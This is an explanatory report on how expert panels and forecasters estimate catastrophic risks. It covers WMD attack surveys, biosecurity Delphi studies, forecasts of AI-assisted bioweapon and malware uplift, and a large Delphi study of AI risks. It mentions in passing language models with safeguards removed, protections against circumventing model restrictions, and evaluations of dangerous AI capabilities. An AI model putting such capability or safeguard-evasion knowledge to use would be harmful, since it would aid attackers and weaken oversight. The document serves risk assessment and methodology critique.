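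Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts were poor predictors, but their calculation supports this only weakly. They treated each five-year average as a constant rate and calculated the chance that three five-year periods would pass without an attack. The chance was between 44% and 61%, depending on the weapon, which they liken to flipping a coin. If the estimates were right, the absence of attacks was about as likely as not, so it hardly counts against them.

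The four results together are stronger evidence. If the risks were independent, the experts' averages would imply only an 8% chance of 15 years without any of these attacks, though the chance is higher if the risks rise and fall together. So the averages were probably too high, but the record is little help in judging whether the right figures were half as large or a hundredth as large.

The experts did clearly worse on a question they agreed on. Lugar asked how many countries would gain nuclear weapons within ten years and called the answers "extremely consistent". Of 77 respondents, 60 said between two and five, and nine said more than five. Only North Korea tested a first weapon in that time, so at least 69 of the 77 guessed too high.

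### The questions and the statistics

Lugar asked about a "major" biological attack with "numerous fatalities" and defined neither term. One expert could have had ten deaths in mind and another ten thousand. He also asked for a single percentage without a range, so respondents couldn't show how unsure they were. Across the eight questions, about 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Booker and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were exactly 50%. People who write 50% often mean "I don't know", and if that happened here, those answers added about six points to the average.

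Almost everyone answered almost every question, although Lugar had let them skip some. Hardly anyone is an expert on nuclear smuggling, disease, chemical weapons and diplomacy at once, so Booker and colleagues conclude that many answers were to questions outside the respondent's field. They recommend asking each expert only the questions that match their expertise.

Booker and colleagues also tested the comparisons Lugar drew from the averages. Lugar wrote that a biological attack within five years was slightly more likely than a nuclear one, but with about 80 widely scattered answers to each question, the gap of 3.3 points could be due to chance. They then estimated the individual answers from the published charts and found that the kind of weapon and the time span together explained only 8% of the variation. Nobody can say what explains the rest, because Lugar published neither the individual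 answers nor the reasons for them.

The survey's most alarming figures were for the combined risk of an attack, "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these came from. They may come from combining the medians as if the four risks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%, although Lugar warned that the risks were not independent.

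### A survey with a purpose

Lugar said openly that he had chosen people whose opinions he valued, and that his study was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons. The 85 respondents included the former senator Sam Nunn, with whom he had created the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union.

When Lugar asked for the top priority in stopping the spread of weapons, 27 of the 85 respondents named the programme or one of its aims, more than named anything else. Booker and colleagues point out that this category combined several aims, while most rival goals were counted separately. No respondent thought their country was spending too much on the problem, and 79% thought it was spending too little. Anonymity protected respondents from one another, but there was still room for capture because Lugar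 chose the experts, the questions and the headings under which he counted the answers.

Critics quoted by Booker and colleagues also argue that people who worry about a threat are more likely to make a career of studying it, and that a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. A panel drawn only from such people may overestimate the danger even if all its members are honest.

Lugar's numbers were publicized without his caveats. The press release, reproduced in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses*, announced that "the world faces a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack". That figure was the average of 79 opinions, and the median was only 20%. The online appendix to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's re-analysis (2024) lists a news site in Ketchikan, Alaska, that repeated the 29% as fact.

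Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and mid-2023. Only 14 criticised its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, 37 gave an average or median and 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Dan Diller, who helped organise the survey, told them the team had emphasised the percentages because those would get the most press attention, although it considered the written answers more informative. The damage may have been limited, since Booker and colleagues found no official policy document that relied on the survey and little sign that it had changed anyone's mind.

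### The 2015 Delphi study

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a more careful study, a two-round Delphi with 59 US experts in fields such as biology, public health, national security and arms control. The researchers specified a biological weapons attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years, rather than a "major" attack.

The answers still ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%, according to an Ars Technica article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Risk* (2015). Experts with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the others, and baby boomers were more likely than younger experts to give high ones. The ten years have now passed without a publicly known attack of this kind. The 100% estimates were therefore wrong, but the average implied a 42.5% chance of no attack.

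The experts agreed somewhat more on who might attack. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015), a set of slides for a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention that year, reported that they thought use by a state significantly less likely than use by a terrorist or other non-state group. They ranked religious extremists as the most likely attackers, but not by a significant margin.

In *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson and colleagues, 2017), 51 of the 59 people asked also agreed that there should be a "red line" that research into biological threats must not cross, but few defined one. A meeting could have reported only the broad support for a red line. Watson and colleagues instead called for more discussion of where the line should be.

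### Why visible disagreement helps

If half the experts put the chance of an attack at 15% and the other half at 100%, the average is 57.5%, but a government would do better to consider the two figures separately. Suppose one safeguard is worth its cost if the chance is above 10%, and another only if it is above 60%. Both figures justify the first, so the government can go ahead with it. Whether the second is justified depends on which half is right, so it is worth paying to find out.

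Biologists may have given lower estimates than security specialists because they know how often laboratory work fails, while security specialists may know more about who wants to attempt an attack. An organiser could test this by asking separately for the chance that a group tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The differences between age groups are harder to attribute to expertise, and an organiser should check whether they reflect evidence or when people began their careers.

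If experts' answers depend on their training, the average depends on the mix of specialists invited. Publishing the results by background lets readers see this, but it can't make up for missing specialists. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, a Delphi study of biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found panellists partly through referrals and acknowledges that it did not recruit specialists in the new technologies the panel discussed.

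Many official reports give readers much less information about the range of expert opinion. In December 2008, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction judged a terrorist attack with such a weapon before the end of 2013 "more likely than not", as D'Agostino and Martin (2009) describe in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. No such attack occurred in that period. The commission deserves credit for making a testable forecast, but a single agreed phrase does not show whether its members' estimates clustered at 55% or ranged from 10% to 95%. Specialists outside the commission objected, as in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010), but readers of the commission's judgement alone would not have known this.

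Workshop reports can be even vaguer. In a summary of a 2026 biosecurity workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR (2026) writes that "many experts" see the United States as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever, without saying how many experts disagreed. Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop on biological weapons under the Chatham House Rule, and the report represents neither a consensus nor the views of any particular participant. That was reasonable for a meeting intended to generate ideas, but a ministry would learn almost nothing from the report about how likely an attack was.

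Exposing disagreement has a drawback, because a range of 1% to 100% lets officials pick whichever figure suits them. Most people who cited Lugar's numbers ignored the spread, even though his charts showed it. Boddie presented the size of the disagreement as a main finding of the Delphi study, which makes it harder to leave out. Delphi also works best when panellists exchange reasons, which can be dangerous in this field. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, the organisers of the 2022 existential risk tournament asked for some forecasts about catastrophic pathogens without written explanations, because the explanations might have helped an attacker.

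### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

Large language models have made these judgements more urgent. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, a rate of about one every 330 years.

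The researchers then described 13 capabilities that models might reach and asked how each would change the estimate. If models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one epidemic every 67 years. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

Conditional forecasts like these don't isolate the effect of one capability. An expert who imagines models matching elite virologists by early 2026 is also imagining rapid AI progress, which might raise the risk in other ways. Asking about 13 dangerous capabilities in a row could also lead people to think each one should raise their estimate.

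Safeguards brought the estimates back down. In a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round their restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. However, the experts had to assume the safeguards were in place, so their estimates are not evidence of how well companies would carry them out.

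The experts' forecasts of when models would reach these capabilities proved wrong within months, by at least five years. Most expected models to reach them between 2030 and 2040, and most expected a model to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025, and that models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological risk. The experts' forecasts of risk may never be tested.

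A minister who saw only the 0.3% baseline would not know that one of the conditions for the much higher estimate had already been met. If a panel states its conditions in advance, officials can tell when one has been met.

### Forecasts scored against a laboratory trial

The next test had the opposite result. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet. The others could also use several language models available in mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

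| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all experts (biosecurity and virology) | 20% | 40% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' actual results did not differ significantly, so the trial found no sign that the models had helped novices finish all three tasks. Most forecasters had expected a large benefit. Superforecasters overestimated the success of the group with language models by 11 points, and virologists overestimated it by 35. For the internet-only group, their errors were about 1 and 23 points, respectively. Biosecurity experts' errors were in between.

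Virologists seem to have misjudged novices' abilities more than AI's effect on them. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, close to the 8 points that the superforecasters' forecasts imply. The main difference was that virologists expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. People who do a task every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner, which is a reason to include some generalists on a panel about what non-experts can do.

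The evidence that superforecasters are better at this is still weak. None of the differences between groups of forecasters were statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the same ranking appeared in more than 75% of the samples, so luck remains a plausible explanation. They also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 forecasters included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. But the answers all came from one trial, so anyone who guessed that novices would do badly was likely to score well on many of the questions.

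The trial was also small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. That range is still well below what the experts predicted, but the superforecasters' 8% forecast for the internet-only group differs from the actual 6.6% by only about one person.

A different trial might have favoured different forecasters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with limited training on computer-based biology tasks and found that language models could bring them to the level of experts or above. Help with computer-based tasks may not carry over to laboratory work, so neither this study nor the laboratory trial can show on its own how much AI raises the risk. The laboratory trial also used models that are now more than a year old.

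### How views changed after the result

Before the trial's results came out, the 77 forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, even though a model had since matched the virologists. The first panel had estimated 1.5% if a model did so, which would have suggested a higher figure. The panels had different members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may react more strongly to an imagined capability than to one that has arrived.

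The middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was not much narrower among the 15 forecasters who were most accurate on the trial. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. For the outbreak risk, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the best forecasters' median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Although the respondents had mostly been wrong about the trial, these modest changes are reasonable because novices' laboratory skills are only one factor in whether an outbreak happens.

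The forecasters' estimates of risk under hypothetical future results also moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to seeing the other forecasts. Because the forecasters saw both at once, nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from evidence and how much from forecasters moving towards one another, as the students in Zurich did. Twelve people also dropped out, which could have narrowed the range if they held unusual views. Showing half the panel only the trial's results would have separated the two influences.

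The forecasters did regard such trials as relevant to the risk. The median forecaster raised their estimate of the chance of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 5% of novices succeeded with the internet alone and 25% with AI. The estimate rose to 1.3% if 50% of novices succeeded. A government could use answers like these to decide in advance which trial result would justify stricter rules.

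For an actual repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a range only slightly wider than the 1.3 points that one more success in a group of 77 would add. This close agreement is a poor reason for confidence, because most of the same people had greatly overestimated the results of the first trial, and the earlier panel had greatly underestimated how fast models would improve on tests.

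## Structured elicitation of AI risk so far

The biosecurity panels examined one danger from AI, while the largest structured elicitation in the field covers 24, from discriminatory software to AI-assisted weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) reports this three-round Delphi study, which Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran between September and November 2025. The 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

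### Who sat on the 272-expert panel

The researchers wrote to people in a database they had compiled from conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two routes reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Other participants came through the researchers' contacts or put themselves forward on a public form. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk.

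Of the 272 people who qualified, 214 finished all three rounds. This 21% dropout is modest for a Delphi study; the pharmacy study that McMillan and colleagues list lost more than half its panel. Losing those 58 people could still have skewed the results if they were unusually sceptical or worried.

Among participants who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% (nine people) at companies that build the most advanced AI. With so few participants, those companies had little chance to steer the result, but the panel also had few members who knew about unreleased systems. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and two people were from Africa.

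Recruitment may have pushed the estimates up because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Participants also rated the severity of risks only in their own areas, where their concern may be highest. Critics of the Lugar survey raised the same objection about weapons specialists. Rating by area also means that each estimate comes from far fewer than 272 people. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems to 34 for environmental harm.

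The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are co-authors. The researchers state that the bank did not influence how the data were collected, analysed or reported. Many of the other authors were panellists, but nobody with a competing interest worked on the design or the analysis.

### How the rounds worked

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional safeguards and again for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

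Between rounds, participants saw charts of the panel's answers, an AI-written summary of the comments, and the anonymous comments themselves. This is close to what Rowe and Wright recommend, because panellists could check the summary against everyone's reasons. The form carried over each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a number unchanged, so a stable answer may reflect haste as well as conviction. The main results give the panel's final answers but not how much people changed them between rounds, though readers can calculate this from the published data.

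The written comments also showed that one question didn't work. It asked about harm to AI systems that might have feelings, one of the 24 risks, but the severity scale listed only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. The instructions told experts to adapt the human rights column. Their comments showed that they found this hard and had interpreted the question in different ways, so the researchers left the ratings out of the main charts. Without the comments, the low scores would have looked like a judgement that the risk was unimportant.

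### Eighteen risks above 10%

The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity. The 95% interval shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
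| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

With safeguards, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. Experts rated every risk as less severe in that scenario. We would expect this when the same person rates a risk with and without safeguards, so the drop is weak evidence that the safeguards would work. The researchers also described the safeguards only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

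"Catastrophic" covered very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and unquantifiable changes such as the global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is probably much more likely than a million deaths, so two experts could give the same risk 20% and 2% because they had different harms in mind. They could also have counted losses differently. One panellist, writing about discrimination, thought it would be very hard to keep the annual cost below $20 billion, and $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years. Someone thinking of a single disaster would not have counted those costs as catastrophic.

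The researchers raised this threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after six people who tested the survey thought the original figure too low, because some current harms already exceed it. The change left a gap in the scale. A $50 billion loss is too large for "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers warn that small changes in the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they chose only as a reference point for comparing risks. Chance could also move some risks across the line. The interval for false information includes 10%, so a similar panel might have put that risk below it.

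An average can also exceed 10% when most experts' estimates are below it. If four-fifths of the experts give a risk 5% and the other fifth give it 35%, the average is 11%. The experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, so the medians would help readers interpret the 18.

The 18 estimates also do not determine the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. With a 10% chance for each risk, that probability would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if a single underlying event would cause them all. The researchers did not ask for this figure and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

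Despite these warnings, the researchers argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing dam safety guidelines. The comparison works only if 10% is a reasonable estimate of how often such catastrophes would happen, but they note that their averages summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. This caveat is easily lost when the findings are presented elsewhere. MIT's web page on the findings, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says near the top that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10% probability.

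Comparisons with other forecasts are inconclusive. The researchers describe their results as within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but an estimate of 10% would meet that standard if a platform's forecast were 1%. Participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were judging events that kill about 800 million people, not one million.

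The study also doesn't separate the risk that AI adds from the risk that already existed. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of each risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that people may associate AI with all these risks simply because companies are building it into almost everything. An organiser could estimate how much risk AI adds by also asking each expert for the chance of the same harm without AI.

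### Which findings are firmer

The order of the top five risks is not informative, because their average severity scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The order was also different when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 27% chose them, and overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth for severity. Some of the difference may come from who was answering, because only those who claimed relevant expertise had rated severity.

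The panel agreed more about who should act. Its members considered AI users and people affected by AI's decisions most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median, with a minimum share exactly on it. That minimum is 60% in the main text but 50% in a supplement, which could affect which ratings count as consensus.

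The researchers point out that the panel disagreed about different kinds of questions. Better evidence could settle who is vulnerable, which is mostly a question of fact, but who is responsible depends largely on value judgments, such as how far up a supply chain blame should go. One panellist compared AI to a knife, arguing that at some point the user becomes more responsible than the manufacturer, while others thought developers should carry most of the burden because they choose the design. A different, equally qualified panel could divide the responsibility differently without either panel making a mistake.

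A 2025 policy Delphi on AI governance asked experts to rate forward-looking AI policies, many of them connected with the EU's AI Act, separately for probability, desirability and importance. A policy Delphi collects opinions on policy options and does not have to end in agreement. In this format, someone who thinks a licensing rule is desirable but improbable can say both, whereas a roundtable remark that licensing "is not realistic" could be a forecast or a polite objection. The probability ratings can eventually be checked against what happens, but the desirability ratings show only what this group of experts wants.

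### The malware workshop

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to ask experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware and install it at a large company. As a baseline for estimating the harm AI adds, professional forecasters had earlier put the group's chance of success without a model at 25%.

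The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of AI systems' security skills. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest puzzle and 330 minutes to solve the hardest.

The researchers invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, which left complete answers from five people. Participants worked online in two separate groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss the puzzle within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

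On average, the experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The individual answers explain why the last range is so wide:

| Fastest human solution | Group A, first estimates | Group A, second estimates | Group B, first estimates | Group B, second estimates |
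|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25.1–30% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the five second estimates average 58%, but each expert's estimate is at least 12 points from that average. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, and that success on isolated puzzles shows little about it.

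After discussion, estimates converged within each group but diverged between the two groups. On the easiest puzzle, most first estimates in both groups were between 25% and 35%. After one five-minute discussion, the groups' first estimates for the next puzzle did not overlap. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had led them to judge how closely a puzzle resembled a real network instead of how hard it was. The groups were too small to show whether discussion caused the split or the members already thought differently. But if the researchers had run only Group A or only Group B, they would have reported a figure near 70% or near 38%, with a misleadingly narrow range.

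The design may also have influenced the answers. Everyone saw the 25% baseline before estimating, although the guide to IDEA warns that experts may anchor on such figures. Some participants said that working through the puzzles in order of difficulty made them want to raise their estimate each time. Others asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time. Those details could change an estimate a lot, and Murray and colleagues conclude that future studies must define the scenario more precisely. They also think participants disagreed mainly about what a benchmark score means for real attacks, and that more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve this.

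### From one step to a whole attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack from start to finish. It estimates the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the damage would roughly double to $207 million. Experts who overstate every factor by 20% would also roughly double the estimate.

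The researchers therefore ask for ranges as well as best guesses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combines the values to give a spread of possible totals. They also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses stay flat, analysts know something is wrong, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to disprove.

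Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine kinds of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. They also disagreed more as the tasks the imagined AI could perform became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems, which policymakers most need to understand.

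In seven of the nine risk models, AI at its current level raised the expected damage. Human panellists covered only one kind of attack. The researchers used language models to simulate experts for all nine, and one specialist checked the results for implausible values. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and publish them so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

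### Accuracy on AI's own progress

Most of these estimates can't be scored for years, if ever, but forecasts of AI's abilities can. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from its 2022 existential risk tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On four questions about AI, both groups had thought the actual result unlikely, and the superforecasters had thought it less likely than the experts had:

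| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Scores on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

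Faster progress in language models lies behind all four results, so they aren't independent evidence for the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If they amount to one surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is weak evidence, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. The experts also weren't more accurate on every AI question. Superforecasters came closer to the result of the laboratory trial with novices than virologists and biosecurity experts did.

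In 2025 the institute's later expert panel considered a harder question about mathematics. It gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that the company's model Claude had helped to find (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized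 Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The panel was right that the event was likely but probably wrong about how soon. Its forecast of 60% by 2040 would get a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But with a constant yearly chance over the 15 years, that forecast implies only about 6% for the first year, and anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given each of the early years a lower chance than that. One early event can't prove that the panel's timing was wrong, since things with a 6% chance do happen, but it fits the pattern in the benchmark results.

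### When a whole field is surprised

These panels underestimated AI progress despite their structured methods. If nearly everyone underestimates progress, the average will be too low however the organiser collects the answers. Recruiting more people of the same kind would only have made the panels more confident in the wrong figure. The tournament encouraged experts and superforecasters to persuade each other over several months, and both groups still underestimated the pace.

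However, the mistake is visible because the forecasters recorded their probabilities in 2022, so anyone can see which group was closer and by how much. A roundtable held that year would probably have drawn on the same people and expectations but produced no forecasts to score.

Organisers can't correct the error by raising every estimate. Panels have underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks, but in this one laboratory trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. Doubling every forecast of AI's effects would have made the laboratory forecasts worse. A government that reads a forecast of rapid technical progress as a forecast of rapid harm would be combining two questions on which panels have different records: what models can do, and what people can do with them.

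The age of the estimates also matters. The 272 experts answered in autumn 2025, a year before the Riemann proof, and the researchers describe their results as a snapshot of a quickly changing field. A body that cites the estimates for the 18 risks in 2028 will be using opinions formed before several generations of AI systems existed.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow to update because they need scarce specialists. Murray and colleagues say they tried language models instead because too few people know both AI and a particular risk. In the nine-attack study, the models received descriptions of different experts, such as a specialist in one kind of cyberattack, and answered as those experts might.

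Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the nine human experts. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models often predicted much less help from AI than the humans did. The models' estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. The models gave narrower ranges, especially for the most capable systems, which is worrying because human experts' ranges are usually too narrow already.

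Nobody knows the true effect of AI on cyberattacks, so these comparisons can't show whether the models or the humans were closer to it. *Scalable Delphi*, a 2026 paper, tested accuracy more directly by including some questions with known answers, taken from three benchmarks of AI capabilities. Its simulated panels exchanged reasons and revised their estimates over several rounds, as in an ordinary Delphi. Their estimates correlated with the known answers at between 0.87 and 0.95, and improved as the panels received more evidence.

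A strong correlation shows that the panels put the answers in roughly the right order, but their estimates can still be wrong. If a panel estimates 10%, 20% and 30% where the true figures are 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is 30 points too low. *Scalable Delphi* also reports that in one comparison a simulated panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. Human panels can disagree widely, though, so this can be a lenient standard. In the malware workshop, two groups with the same instructions ended more than 30 points apart on the hardest puzzle.

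Simulated panels may also be little better than a single answer, because averaging helps only when members make different errors, and twenty characters played by one model all rely on the same training data. Making one character a virologist and another an economist changes what each talks about, but it can't give either of them information that the model lacks, so their agreement should count as roughly one opinion.

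By 2026 forecasters were disputing whether language models could already match superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up in late 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to the start of 2028. Such comparisons depend partly on what information the models have. A model that can see a prediction market's current price can do well by copying it, which shows little about how well it would estimate a risk that has no market.

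Whether a model can match superforecasters on ForecastBench has limited relevance to AI risk, because the benchmark's questions are resolved within months. A model that matched them could still share their errors about AI's progress. Good short-run scores can't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust, and this is also true of the tournament's human forecasters. But a ministry can ask a human expert to explain an unusual figure, and may learn about an unpublished incident.

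Simulated panels are better suited to preparing a human elicitation than to replacing it. An organiser could test fifty wordings of a draft question on a model within an hour to see which ones change the answer, or have the simulated experts look for undefined terms. In the malware workshop, the human experts had to raise such problems during the session, with only five minutes to discuss each puzzle.

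## What AI roundtables and consultations have produced

Structured panels on AI risk are still mostly research projects. Governments and international bodies more often collect advice on AI through meetings and public consultations. Nobody has scored that advice, but many organisers publish reports, transcripts or participant lists. Readers can often use these to work out who chose the participants and the question, and how the organiser handled disagreement.

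### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, runs a series of meetings called the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. Its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) describes the seventh meeting, which brought 140 people to London on December 4, 2025. UNESCO and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, were partners. Speakers came from the European Commission, the UN, NATO and Anthropic, among others.

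In the afternoon, two groups met behind closed doors under the Chatham House Rule. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* covers one of them, a group of 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes. The organisers asked what infrastructure governments, industry and civil society need to monitor, report, prevent and respond to serious AI incidents. The question assumes that they need some, so anyone who thought existing regulators could cope would have had to challenge it before answering.

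Staff transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the text with a software platform. They warn that the published points "do not represent consensus among participants" and are ideas that gained "notable support", but they don't report how many participants supported each one.

The account of how to define an "incident" is more useful. Participants identified disputes over whether the term should cover near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and diffuse harms such as rapid job losses. A legislator drafting a reporting law can use this list directly, because how each dispute is settled changes what companies would have to report.

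The Future Society says that the agenda grew out of months of policy research, advocacy and coalition-building. It had co-presented a campaign for international "red lines" on AI at the UN that September, and the other closed session covered how to establish enforceable red lines. An advocacy group can steer a meeting through its agenda just as a company can. The agenda is not evidence that the organisers kept opponents away, but a session on how to set red lines is poorly suited to testing whether they are a good idea.

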